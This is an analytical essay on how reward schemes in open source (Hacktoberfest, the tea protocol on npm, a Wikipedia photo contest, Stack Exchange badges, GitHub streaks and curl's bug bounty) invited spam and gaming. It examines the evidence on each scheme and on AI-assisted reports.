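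The last major change was a penalty for spam. DigitalOcean began to enforce bans in 2021, and by the following year anyone with two pull requests identified as spam faced permanent disqualification (Quincy, 2022, *Hacktoberfest*). Participants still earned the reward when their pull requests were accepted, but the ban made repeated attempts risky. If it had applied under the old rules, and maintainers had caught half of all low-effort pull requests, a spammer would have had about a 19% chance of getting four through before a second was labeled spam. Without the ban, a spammer who kept trying would eventually have succeeded.

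This protection still relied on maintainers to apply labels, though they now had less reason to. If they closed a bad pull request without labeling it, its author earned nothing from it but could keep submitting to other projects.

### Friends who approved each other's work

Anyone can create a repository and become its maintainer, so the acceptance rule was easy to get around. Quincy recalled that in 2020 people created fake repositories, had their friends send pull requests and approved them. Repositories made only to earn shirts had existed before the new rule, but a friend's approval was enough to satisfy it.

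DigitalOcean at first tolerated some cheating on purpose. In the October 2020 discussion, an organiser said that it was "essentially encouraging" people who only wanted a shirt to practise in their own repositories. The organiser argued that trying to block all cheating would send more spam back to real projects. This was a reasonable trade, because DigitalOcean lost only some shirts to fake repositories, while spam on real projects used up maintainers' time. But it also devalued the shirt, which one participant complained now meant only "I know how to open a PR on Github".

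The trade also became less attractive when shirts were scarce, because a cheater could take one that would otherwise have gone to an honest contributor. In 2022 there were reward kits for 40,000 people, and others who finished could have a tree planted instead.

DigitalOcean was stricter from 2021 onward. *Hacktoberfest 2021 Recap* (Quincy, 2021) reports that it excluded more of the repositories that encouraged low-effort contributions. Anyone could report a suspicious repository, and software excluded those that were reported repeatedly. Pull requests to an excluded repository didn't count towards the reward, but they didn't count as spam against the sender either.

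In 2020, participants sent 17,260 pull requests to excluded repositories, nearly twice the 9,598 that maintainers labelled as spam or invalid. Matt Cowley, the lead engineer for the event's software, explains in *hacktoberfest-data* that excluded repositories also accounted for a much larger share of pull requests than spam did in 2023. DigitalOcean never reviewed some of the repositories that people reported. Ecosyste.ms' *Hacktoberfest-2021* lists a repository whose maintainers offered to accept "all kinds of programs" and told visitors that four successful pull requests would get them the shirt.

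Another rule from 2021 could have made this worse. Maintainers could earn the same rewards as contributors by accepting valid pull requests (GitHub, 2021). This was a fair way to thank reviewers, but it also gave them a reason to accept more pull requests, and two friends with a fake repository could both hope to benefit.

### Participation with and without the shirt

In 2023 DigitalOcean replaced the shirt with a digital badge because it had concluded that the shirt fuelled spam. Registrations fell by a third from the year before, to 98,855 (Quincy, 2023, *The 10th anniversary of Hacktoberfest is a wrap!*), and contributions fell by almost two-thirds. Average contributions per registered person dropped from 2.3 to 1.2. The badge was still the advertised reward in 2024 (DigitalOcean, 2024, *Hacktoberfest 2024*). The shirt returned in 2025, when participants needed six pull requests instead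 of four, but even fewer people registered than in 2023 (DigitalOcean, 2025, *Hacktoberfest 2025 wrapup*).

| Year | Registered | Finished | Accepted pull requests or contributions | Main reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 169,886 | 66,798 | 269,331, plus 114,944 under the old rule | Shirt or tree | DigitalOcean |
| 2021 | Over 141,000 | 46,676 | 294,451 | Shirt or tree | Quincy |
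| 2022 | 146,891 | – | 335,000 | Shirt or tree | Quincy |
| 2023 | 98,855 | – | 118,469 | Digital badge | Quincy |
| 2024 | – | – | – | Digital badge | DigitalOcean |
| 2025 | 56,768 | – | 87,929 | Shirt and badge | DigitalOcean |

Dashes mark missing figures. For 2022, 2023 and 2025, DigitalOcean reported completed "contributions", which should mean accepted pull requests because only those counted.

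Cowley thought the change of reward probably caused the decline in 2023, and participants' survey answers support this. In *Hacktoberfest Post-Event Survey Results* (Quincy, 2024), people who hadn't finished mostly blamed a lack of time and a reward that didn't motivate them enough, and respondents' favourite prizes were a free T-shirt or a similar item. One year-round contributor said the shirt had been a reason to do more in October, so it evidently encouraged some useful work along with the spam.

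But we can't tell from the figures how much of the fall came from removing the shirt. Interest might have declined anyway, and bringing the shirt back in 2025 didn't restore the numbers. By then the requirement was higher and far fewer repositories were taking part, 23,592 compared with 139,422 in 2023. freeCodeCamp, which teaches people to program, was one of the projects that stayed away. Its *HACKTOBERFEST 2025* (2025) gave the return of the shirt as the reason, citing fears that spam would take maintainers away from legitimate contributions.

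It is just as hard to say which of the new rules reduced spam. DigitalOcean introduced the opt-in rule, the acceptance requirement and the longer window within days of each other. In 2021 it also enforced the rules more strictly, gave better guidance and publicized the shirt less. The video had caused an unusual surge, so spam might have fallen in 2021 even under the old rules. Accepted pull requests rose by 9% that year while registrations fell by about 17%, but the pull request figures are only roughly comparable. The 2020 figure leaves out all pull requests that counted before October 3, some of which maintainers may have merged, and the 2021 figure includes merge requests, GitLab's equivalent of pull requests.

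Counts of spam are even less reliable. Maintainers labelled 9,598 pull requests as spam or invalid in 2020, only 1.5% of the 621,104 that participants made. By that measure, 2020 was a better year than 2018. Maintainers had little need to apply labels once unaccepted pull requests stopped counting, and some had probably been too busy before then. A further 172,599 pull requests went to repositories that weren't taking part. Some of these may have been spam and others ordinary work by people who happened to have registered.

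### The maintainers who liked it

For some projects, the event worked as intended. David Peter, the maintainer of the program bat, opted in after the rules changed in 2020 and wrote three tasks with instructions for first-time contributors. He reported receiving 129 pull requests, of which he and his colleagues rejected three, and no spam (Peter, 2020, *Hacktoberfest 2020*). Most of the pull requests were small additions to the tests or documentation. He said a first contribution takes somewhat more of a maintainer's time than usual, but he thought getting people started was the point of the event.

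Larger organisations had similar experiences. Microsoft's *Hacktoberfest 2018 results* (2018) reports that more than 70% of participants in the company's projects that year had never contributed to one before. MongoDB's *5 Key Takeaways from Hacktoberfest 2020* (2020) reports over 100 contributions from more than 50 people to O-FISH, one of the database company's open-source projects. Appwrite, a software company that also sponsored the event, prepared 280 tasks in 2021 and received 1,237 pull requests from 449 people.

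Projects could benefit from Hacktoberfest without the shirt. Mautic, which makes marketing software, gained over 50 new contributors in 2024, according to its *Celebrating our most successful Hacktoberfest yet* (2024). Mattermost's *Hacktoberfest 2024 recap* (2024) reports that the messaging project received 174 pull requests from 38 people that year, 10% more than in 2023. Both projects offered digital badges.

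These are mostly projects that prepared for the event and were pleased enough to write about it. Quincy's survey of people who had signed up in 2023 is somewhat broader. Among self-identified maintainers, 59% agreed that the event was valuable for their project, 31% were neutral and 10% disagreed. Only 22% of the 1,237 respondents were maintainers, so these percentages are based on about 270 people. The survey also missed maintainers who had never signed up, including any whom the 2020 flood had put off. Neither the survey nor the projects' reports show how many newcomers were still contributing a year later, so we can't use them to judge how well the event recruits newcomers. DigitalOcean published encouraging stories from individuals, including a man who opened his first pull request in 2017 and was organising Hacktoberfest events by 2021, but it chose which stories to publish.

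### Hacktoberfest without pull requests

In 2026, pull requests stopped counting towards Hacktoberfest rewards altogether. Major League Hacking (MLH), which organises programming events, and DEV, an online community for programmers, now run the event with DigitalOcean. MLH's *Hacktoberfest 2026* (2026) explains that maintainers had begun to burn out under low-effort pull requests, and that AI tools had made the problem worse by making them trivially easy to produce. Hacktoberfest's *Common questions* (2026) repeats this explanation and adds that the organisers were acting on feedback from maintainers.

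The acceptance rule had kept most low-effort proposals from earning anything in real projects, but maintainers still had to look at them. Ending the reward removes one motive for sending them, though others remain. Maintainers were complaining about the volume of low-effort pull requests well before October, and by February 2026 GitHub let them limit pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off.

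Participants now meet at more than 300 local and online events to learn about open-source AI and build things with it. According to *Everything You Need To Know About Hacktoberfest 2026* (Lee, Swift and Halpern, 2026), they can collect virtual stickers for what they do and receive real ones by post once they have enough. Local hosts hand out T-shirts while supplies last and judge the projects built at their events. The organisers are still rewarding participation, which is easy to count, but the hosts who now have to review the results applied for the job.

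## Points and tokens for activity in volunteer projects

Hacktoberfest's rules had gaps, but they let a maintainer decide whether a pull request counted. The tea protocol, a scheme to pay open-source developers in a cryptocurrency called TEA, used a formula instead. According to Andrew Nesbitt's *what happened to tea* (2026), Max Howell, who founded the company behind the protocol with Timothy Lewis, had made no money from Homebrew, a popular tool he wrote for installing software. Investors put about $17 million into the company.

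The founders meant to pay authors for useful code. Code that thousands of programs rely on is probably useful, but a few people with a script could fake that reliance in bulk.

### How tea turned dependencies into tokens

Programmers rarely write everything themselves. The calendar program might work out time zones with a *package*, which is ready-made code that somebody else has published. The time-zone package is a *dependency* of the calendar, and the calendar is one of the package's *dependents*. Programmers share packages through online registries. The largest one that tea supported is npm, the registry for JavaScript.

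To register a package, its owner signs up on tea's website with the GitHub account that owns the code (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, *Spilling the Tea*, 2025). The site generates a file called tea.yaml, which links the package to the owner's digital wallet. Once the owner adds the file to the package and the site validates it, the package can earn tokens every day in proportion to a score called teaRank.

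Tea's designers modelled teaRank on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links that point to them. They haven't published the exact formula but have said it uses a logarithmic scale and depends largely on how many other packages rely on the registered one, directly or indirectly. In February 2024, tea opened a trial version in which participants earned points that would convert to tokens at launch. Tea reported nearly 200,000 sign-ups in the first week.

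Publishing a package on npm is free, and declaring a dependency takes one line. A spammer could therefore register one package and publish a thousand empty ones that depended on it. Each empty package could list dozens of dependencies, so the same thousand could depend on many registered packages at once.

A logarithmic scale rewards spreading effort across many packages. If, for illustration, the score were the base-10 logarithm of the number of dependents, a widely used package with 10,000 dependents would score 4. A spammer with ten registered packages and 1,000 empty ones that each depended on all ten would score 3 on each registered package, or 30 in total.

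Tea had expected some cheating, so its formula limits how much of its influence a package can pass on to its own dependencies. This is meant to stop the owner of a popular package from boosting dozens of worthless ones by declaring them as dependencies. Tea also monitors how quickly each registered package gains direct and indirect dependents. But Wyss and colleagues found it unclear how large a change would trigger this defence, and they pointed out that a spammer could publish slowly enough to imitate natural growth.

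Tea Inc's original plan, announced in 2022, included outside reviewers who would vouch for packages and risk losing some of their own tokens if they acted against the network's interest. The trial's registration steps established who owned a package, but not whether it did anything.

### Counting the spam

Wyss and colleagues archive npm packages as people upload them. In March 2025, they searched all 3,884,532 packages in their archive and found 50,953 with a tea.yaml file. Another 484,595 packages depended on at least one of these, directly or indirectly. The two groups together made up 13.8% of npm.

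To separate spam from ordinary software, Wyss and colleagues looked for packages that met all three of these criteria:

- The package first appeared in 2024 or later, around the start of the trial or after it.
- It had no more than 350 downloads a week, the most that npm's maintainers thought automated programs alone would produce.
- It either contained a tea.yaml file or depended on a package already judged to be spam.

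This filter caught 50,251 of the registered packages, or 98.6%, and 149,106 of their dependents. A second search, through other packages from the same accounts, added 7,744, for a total of 207,101.

These are estimates, and the filter can err in both directions. A programmer who published a small, legitimate package in 2024, registered it with tea and attracted few users would have met all three criteria. Some of the packages may also have been attempts to test the system rather than to profit from it. The filter also never flags packages created before 2024. RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, reported a six-year-old package with over 100,000 downloads whose owner added a tea.yaml file to collect rewards. The filter would have missed a similar package on npm because of its age. Owners could also easily evade the download limit by repeatedly downloading their own packages, and the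 limit is based on an npm estimate from 2014.

Other evidence suggests that most of the 207,101 flagged packages were spam. The number of new packages rose sharply in early 2024, and the spike almost disappears when the flagged packages are excluded. People who write their own software don't usually produce thousands of packages with the same file structure, but only 2.7% of the flagged packages had a structure that no other package in the group shared, compared with 73.6% of the tea-related packages that passed the filter and 49% of a random sample from npm.

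The flagged packages came from 5,442 accounts, which averaged 38 each, compared with about two for other accounts. Only 30 accounts had both flagged and unflagged packages. Wyss and colleagues take this as reassurance that the filter is consistent, although in their second search they looked for more spam from accounts they had already flagged, which would itself reduce the overlap. They also grouped accounts whose packages depended on one another and found one cluster of four accounts with 7,224 packages.

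Only 702 registered packages passed the filter, and seven packages with a tea.yaml file had more than 100,000 downloads a week. About 16,300 npm packages are that popular, so tea had attracted 0.04% of the packages it most wanted to reward. Those seven accounted for nearly all of the 327,745 dependents that seemed legitimate. The formula could evidently identify important packages, but very few of their maintainers had signed up.

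DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam* reports that the security company Phylum counted more than 890,000 new packages on npm in six months of 2024 and estimated that between 613,000 and 667,000 of them were tea spam. That is about three times the total that Wyss and colleagues reached a few months later. Removals don't explain the gap, because 93.8% of the packages that Wyss and colleagues flagged were still on npm. The two groups must have defined tea spam differently, and the lower figure seems safer because its criteria are public.

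### A dozen accounts and a script

In November 2025, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, announced that it had found over 150,000 malicious packages, more than Wyss and colleagues had suggested for any single group. *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* (2025) describes how AWS researchers introduced a new detection rule on October 24 and had traced the packages to a coordinated campaign by November 12. They looked for tea.yaml files, copied or minimal code, predictable names and packages that depended on each other in circles. The count can't be added to the 207,101, because the campaign had been running for nearly two years and the two sets probably overlap.

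AWS called the campaign "self-replicating", and SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* went further by attributing it to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Philipp Burckhardt of Socket, a company that scans packages for security threats, objected that no such copying had happened.

Burckhardt (2025) explains in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm* that npm fetches every package's dependencies along with it, which is why installing one of the spam packages brought in many more, as some coverage had pointed out. The packages contained a script that invented names and published new packages in an endless loop, but a person had to start it by hand. If it had started during installation, it would have crashed because a file it needed would have been missing. Most people who install packages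 also aren't logged in to publish any. Burckhardt found no hijacked accounts and traced the packages to about a dozen accounts created for the purpose.

Limiting how much each account can publish would have slowed the flood of packages, and so would ending the reward. If a dozen accounts published all 150,000, they averaged 12,500 each, far more than anyone would publish by hand. Securing programmers' computers can protect them against a worm, but it wouldn't have prevented any of these packages.

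### What the farmers earned and who cleaned up

The spammers probably didn't make much money. Sonatype, another security company, contacted a developer who had published 13,995 packages that depended on one another. The developer said the aim had been to push a package up the search rankings, that it hadn't worked, and that the packages had earned no tea rewards. The stated aim isn't entirely convincing, since every package contained a tea.yaml file. The lack of earnings is plausible, because the trial awarded points whose value depended on a launch that was still two years away.

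Tea halted rewards for the affected period in November 2025 and promised new rules against spam. When TEA began trading on a cryptocurrency exchange in June 2026, its price fell 75% in the first official hour. A week later, the 100 billion tokens were worth about $7 million in total. Some people who had spent two years collecting points in the trial complained that they weren't eligible for the free tokens they had expected.

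None of this discouraged the spam while the trial was running. Once a script is running, publishing another empty package takes almost no effort, so even a slim chance of a small reward makes it worthwhile. Tea had most of the problems of paying for packages before it had paid anyone much.

The junk packages created work for other organisations. RubyGems tightened its publishing limits and blocked accounts, and DevClass reports that team member Maciej Mensfeld complained about attempts to exploit the registry that "divert our resources". Every service that copies or scans npm also had to process the packages. Burckhardt considers them a nuisance rather than a danger to programmers, but says that having so many of them makes it harder to detect packages that do contain malicious code. By mid-November 2025, npm had removed up to 150,000 packages from the latest campaign, after the Open Source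 Security Foundation, an industry body, listed them as malicious.

The trial also made extra work for maintainers. Early on, people hoping to claim the rewards opened pull requests that added tea.yaml files to popular projects they didn't own. Howell called these pull requests "disgusting and counter productive". Like the Hacktoberfest spam, they were proposals, but maintainers had to close them without a label that could disqualify them from rewards.

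### Photographs for Wikipedia articles

Rewards for activity also cause problems where nobody is trying to make a living from them. Wikipedia Pages Wanting Photos is a yearly contest that asks people to add pictures to articles without any. Wikimedia Australia's *Wikipedia Pages Wanting Photos 2025* (2025) invited Australians to photograph landmarks, plants, animals and events for that year's contest, which ran through July and August. Participants can also use pictures already in Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's shared library of free images. They mark their edits with a hashtag, and the main prizes go to the people who illustrate the most articles.

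On most Wikipedia articles, an edit appears as soon as someone saves it, and other volunteers check it later if they notice it. In a contest that counts pictures added to articles, a participant who wants to win can search the image library for an article's title, insert the first plausible result and move on within a minute. Checking that the picture shows the right village, and not another with the same name, takes much longer and adds nothing to the participant's total.

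Editors of the English Wikipedia complained about this kind of haste. Some participants had added pictures that showed the wrong subject, were of poor quality or told readers nothing about the topic. The articles' regular editors had to find and undo these mistakes, and a wrong picture can mislead readers for a long time if nobody who knows the subject checks it.

The contest differs from tea in that a photograph added to an unillustrated article is usually an improvement, even when the person who added it cared only about the prize, while an empty package is useless to everyone but its author. In Braganza's terms, the angle between proxy and goal is small when people edit at an ordinary pace and grows as they hurry. The organisers can also review the marked edits and disqualify a participant, but this works better against a few fast editors than against many slightly careless ones.

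### Points for edits and badges for reviews

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow, rewards new users' suggested edits only after experienced users approve them. Each approved edit to another person's question or answer earns two points of *reputation*, a public score that brings privileges such as the right to edit without approval. A user can earn at most 1,000 points this way, so nobody can build a large score from minor corrections alone.

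Stack Exchange rewards suggested edits when reviewers accept them, which should discourage useless edits as long as reviewers read them. But it also rewards the reviewers with badges that appear on their profiles. They get a bronze badge for their first review in a queue, a silver one for 250 and a gold one for 1,000, and careless reviews count as much as careful ones.

Badges like these change what people do. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) cites earlier research which found that Stack Overflow users changed their behaviour markedly as they approached the threshold for a badge, then soon returned to their old habits. New badges often produced sudden shifts across the whole site.

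The quickest way to earn the gold badge is to approve every suggested edit, because an approval takes one click and a rejection may require a reason. The person who suggested the edit also benefits, since approval earns them two points. The friends who approved each other's pull requests during Hacktoberfest had to arrange it, but here two strangers can produce the same result without communicating.

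Stack Exchange responded by testing reviewers. It mixes items with a known correct answer into the queue, such as an edit that inserts nonsense into a good post, and tells reviewers afterwards whether they passed. Those who fail too often temporarily lose the right to review.

Even infrequent tests can catch someone who isn't reading. Suppose one item in twenty is a test and half of the tests call for a rejection. A reviewer who approves everything will fail one test in every forty reviews, or 25 in the 1,000 reviews needed for a gold badge, while a careful reviewer will fail hardly any. The site doesn't have to check the 950 decisions that weren't tests.

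The tests are much less effective against a reviewer who reads each item but approves anything that isn't plainly absurd. Each test needs an answer that nobody could reasonably dispute, but the suggestions that are hard to judge make a post only slightly better or slightly worse. Reviewers can also recognise some tests by comparing the original post with the version in the queue. The tests therefore set a minimum standard of attention, and how well reviewers decide beyond that still depends on whether they care about the site.

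### GitHub's streak counters

GitHub once used a simpler reward. Below the activity calendar on each user's profile, it displayed the user's current and longest streaks of consecutive days with a contribution. Streaks earned no prize, although they might have impressed an employer looking at the profile. On May 19, 2016, GitHub removed both streak counts without warning.

Moldon and colleagues treated the removal as a natural experiment, an event that researchers don't control but that resembles an experimental treatment. If people kept up their streaks only because they liked to work every day, hiding the count should have made no difference. The researchers reconstructed daily records, covering more than 290 million contributions, for 433,138 developers who had made at least 100 commits and whose location they could infer. They needed the locations to know when each developer's day began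 and ended.

The share of developers on a streak of more than 20 days fell soon after the change, in one of the largest drops in three years. The share recovered from drops caused by holidays and service failures, but not from this one. Moldon and colleagues compared streaks of at least 14 days that began in the first ten weeks of 2016 with those that began in the same weeks of 2017. The proportion that went on to exceed 100 days fell from 4.4% to 2.0%.

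The streak counters seem to have had a strong effect on a small group of developers, but most had never paid much attention to them. The average streak that began on a Monday lasted between two and two and a half days both before and after the counters disappeared, and only about one in 200 lasted more than a week. Developers whose streaks had already passed 200 days when the counters disappeared didn't stop at once.

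Developers in that group had sometimes made only the one contribution a day needed to keep a streak alive. Within streaks of 60 days or more, they made exactly one contribution on 36% of days in the year before the change and 32% in the year after. Towards the end of these streaks, when developers had the most to lose, the share fell from over 40% to about 36%. Moldon and colleagues think it unlikely that people who logged in for a single contribution did useful work. However, they didn't examine the contributions, and a single commit can be an important fix.

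The evidence on weekend work is less clear. Weekends accounted for 21.88% of all contributions in the year before the change and 21.79% in the year after. Among developers with a streak of at least 20 days, the share fell from 24.33% to 23.99%. Moldon and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the weeks around the change and estimated far larger drops, of 9.9 percentage points with one week on either side, 3.7 with two and 2.4 with three. Because the estimate shrinks so quickly as weeks are added, it may depend heavily on what happened in those particular weeks, and the long Memorial Day weekend in the United States fell less than two weeks after the change. The researchers repeated the analysis with false dates and found no earlier week in 2016 with as large a drop as the real one, but some weeks that autumn came close.

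The counters may also have spread the habit between friends. Before the change, 38.6% of developers who had kept a streak of at least eight days were connected to someone else who had, compared with 26.5% a year later. Some decline was inevitable because there were fewer such streaks and the later figure covered only twelve months. A measure that adjusts for the number of streaks fell by about a third for streaks of 15 days and by half for those of 32 days, but didn't fall for those of eight.

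Some developers kept working towards a target without a counter. Moldon and colleagues followed more than 1,600 developers who had joined challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up soon after the counters were removed, but others went on to reach 100 days, and a large number of those stopped almost immediately afterwards. They had chosen the target themselves and could track their progress in a journal.

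### Who could produce the count, and at what cost

The GitHub counters were as easy to cheat as tea was. Developers can set a commit's date by hand, so they could create a streak of any length in an afternoon. Moldon and colleagues removed the obvious cases and assumed that the rest were rare. If that is right, most people with year-long streaks did the work even though they could have faked it, presumably because a forged streak would have meant nothing to them. That concern did not stop people from publishing empty packages on npm.

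| Count that earned the reward | Who could produce it | Cost of one more | Who dealt with poor work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages that depend on a registered one (tea) | Anyone, alone | One run of a script | Registries and security companies |
| Articles with a new photograph (Wikipedia) | Anyone, alone | About a minute | The articles' regular editors |
| Approved edits (Stack Exchange) | A contributor, with reviewers' approval | A small correction | Reviewers, then later readers |
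| Completed reviews (Stack Exchange) | Any experienced user, alone | One click | Later editors, and the site through its tests |
| Days in a row with a contribution (GitHub) | Anyone, alone | One commit, or a false date | Mostly the developers themselves |

The size of a reward is a poor guide to the damage it does. The streak counters paid nothing and still got some people to work for the sake of a number, but those people mostly wasted their own time. Of the 290 million contributions in the study, only 12.8 million were pull requests or issues (reports and requests addressed to a project), which need someone else's attention. Tea's reward was a token that hardly anyone could yet sell, and it led people to fill other people's registries with hundreds of thousands of packages. Both cases showed the adversarial kind of Goodhart effect, but tea did much more harm because each fake package burdened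 someone else and a script could produce any number of them.

The spam also affected organisations that had never agreed to take part. DigitalOcean was embarrassed by the Hacktoberfest spam and, because it ran the event, could ask maintainers to opt in. Npm had no say in tea's formula and could only delete packages after people had published them. Wyss and colleagues therefore recommend that designers of such schemes report suspected spam directly to the registries, since the designers know which accounts and wallets are claiming rewards.

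They also recommend checking the number of dependents against other signs of use, such as downloads and the stars that GitHub users give to projects they like. A package with thousands of dependents and almost no downloads is an obvious fake. Spammers can inflate downloads too, but keeping several counts consistent and growing at a believable rate takes more work than adding a line to a file.

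## Bug bounties that pay for the finding and not the repair

Companies and open-source projects offer bug bounties to outsiders who find *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could exploit, and report them privately. Unlike Tea, which scored packages by formula without anyone looking at them first, a bug bounty pays only after someone has checked the report and found it correct. Even so, several well-known open-source bounties stopped paying or stopped taking reports in 2026. Some had received too many worthless reports. Others faced a newer problem, with researchers finding real flaws faster than maintainers could repair them.

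### From a report to a repair

Suppose a researcher discovers that an invitation with a very long title can make the calendar program run an attacker's code. The researcher reports the flaw, usually through a platform such as HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations. The project's security team quickly sets aside duplicates and obvious mistakes in a first assessment called *triage*. It then tries to reproduce the remaining faults and confirms which are real vulnerabilities. Many bounties pay at this point, with larger sums for more severe flaws.

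Someone still has to fix the code, release a new version and publish an *advisory*, a notice that tells users what was wrong and which versions are affected. The maintainers usually do this work, but they don't get the bounty.

A bounty therefore already pays on acceptance, but the outcome the project wants is a repaired flaw. The bounty for curl, the data-transfer tool, came closer than most to paying for that outcome. According to Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, a reporter could claim the money only after the team had closed the report and made it public. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for open-source projects. Its rules, published by HackerOne (2026), required maintainers to have repaired the flaw and issued an advisory before anyone applied for payment. The finder didn't have to do any of the repair work to be paid.

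Delaying payment gave curl little extra protection against bad reports. In the two-type model, paying on completion helped because the extra step filtered out low-effort work that reviewers had let through. But a confirmed vulnerability needs repairing whether the person who found it worked for a week or typed one request into an AI tool, so nearly every confirmed report would still earn the bounty.

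### Curl's bounty

Between 2019 and January 2026, curl's bug bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of roughly $1,150 each. The project's vulnerability list shows some larger awards, including $2,540 for each of two medium-severity flaws published in January 2026. These are small sums for software with an estimated thirty billion installations.

Most reports were of little use, even in the good years. Stenberg's *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in* counted 520 reports by 2025. Of these, 78 (15%) described real vulnerabilities and another 104 (20%) described ordinary bugs, which were useful to know about but earned no reward. The team had marked only 11 as AI slop, and the other 327 were wrong or irrelevant for other reasons. Reviewers were reading almost two useless reports for every useful one, yet they had no backlog.

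The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities then fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg blamed a surge in AI slop and a decline in the quality of the other reports, whose submitters had presumably also been misled by AI but hid it better. He also suggested that researchers might have found most of the easy flaws in the first five years. If so, the share would have fallen somewhat even without AI, because careful researchers would also have been less likely to find something.

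Rejecting a report took a long time. In July 2025, Stenberg wrote that each one occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If the share of real reports drops from 15% to 5%, the team has to assess twenty reports to find one vulnerability, up from about seven. Even at 1.5 person-hours per report, the review time behind each confirmed vulnerability would have risen from 10 hours to 30, before anyone began to repair it.

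Sending a bad report took little effort by comparison. Suppose a careless report had a 1-in-200 chance of describing a real vulnerability. At curl's average award of $1,150, its expected payout would be $5.75, so anyone who could produce one for less had a reason to send it. Paying only for confirmed flaws no longer separated careful researchers from careless ones.

Curl stopped paying bug bounties on January 31, 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project as saying that the money gave people "too strong incentives" to report invented problems in bad faith. Curl also stopped helping researchers claim rewards from other sources. Otherwise, people could have kept sending it reports in the hope that someone else would pay them.

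### What changed after the payments stopped

Besides ending its bounty, curl moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, where the team found that it couldn't publish rejected reports, label reports as slop or discuss a report without its author seeing. On March 1 it moved back to HackerOne, still without a bounty. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wrote that the flood had largely stopped in the meantime. He wondered whether the move to GitHub was part of the reason, and whether going back would "open the gates" again.

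Reports returned, but they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported in April that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% described real vulnerabilities. Almost all showed signs of AI use, including their wording and detailed duplicates that people working independently were unlikely to have written.

| Period | Bounty | Where reports went | Volume | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
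|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Much lower | – |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Curl was receiving twice as many reports as in 2025, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities was at least three times as high, so it was learning of real vulnerabilities at least six times as fast. The number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities had also risen, by roughly 80%, although many described ordinary bugs.

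Curl's experience doesn't establish that the bounty caused the slop or that ending it brought back careful researchers. The timing fits, and people who only wanted money no longer had a reason to write to curl, but the payment ended, the platform changed twice and AI tools improved sharply, all within weeks of each other. When someone asked what curl had done to get better reports, Stenberg, again as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

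Evidence from other projects mostly supports that answer. Comparable programmes that paid bounties had seen no surge like curl's, so a bounty can't have been enough to cause one. In the spring, maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend as curl, although not all of them had just ended a bounty. Better tools would explain a change in so many projects at once, but his poll was informal, and maintainers who were getting many reports were probably more likely to answer it.

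Even so, ending the bounty may well have deterred some of the people who sent slop, and February's lull is consistent with that. But we can't tell how much of the lull came from the missing reward and how much from reporters not knowing where to go. A fair test would compare similar projects on the same platform, some of which stopped paying while others continued.

Curl has received more reports than ever since it stopped paying for them. One reason is that it still names researchers in its advisories, which they value. Aisle, a security company that uses AI to examine code, has found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities and advertised its results on its blog. Public credit also depends on the project accepting the report, but withholding credit wouldn't save the project money and would probably offend its best reporters.

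The price of AI may also affect how many reports arrive. In late April, curl went several days without one, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026*, half-jokingly suggested that a rise in AI prices was the reason.

### Real flaws, found too quickly

The lull didn't last. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* described receiving 18 reports within 24 hours. Two years earlier, curl had taken two months to receive that many. By late May, it was averaging more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

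A correct report creates more work for the team than one they can reject. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) lists what he does for each correct one: verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write the repair, find out when the flaw entered the code, write a detailed advisory and discuss it all with the researcher and the team. Halfway to its next release, curl already had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce. Stenberg was working more than ever, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

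Better reports can therefore leave maintainers with more to do. In 2025, twenty reports typically contained at most one vulnerability. In 2026, twenty would contain about three, plus eight or nine ordinary bugs, since around 43% of that year's reports described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. The team had moved from rejecting reports to repairing bugs, which is a better use of its time, but that time is still limited.

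In June, curl announced a pause on accepting vulnerability reports, which ran from July 1 to August 3. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, presented it as a holiday for the maintainers. curl still accepted ordinary bug reports and pull requests, and customers with paid support contracts could still get help with security problems. Anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August or buy a contract.

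The maintainers felt better within days and went back to reviewing new features. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, recalled only one report during the month, sent to his private address, which he ignored. No company bought a support contract to get around the closed queue, so commercial users were either unworried or unwilling to pay. Stenberg thought it unlikely that attackers had gained an advantage but said it was too early to know. Closing the queue gave the maintainers a rest but didn't repair any flaws that researchers found in July, and the security teams he belonged to at other projects saw no comparable slowdown.

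A project that turns reports away also risks missing an important one. On September 15, Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high severity, making it curl's first at that level since 2023. Curl had offered no money for this flaw or for the 21 less serious ones also pending. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team would release its next version early, on October 14, with fixes for all 22.

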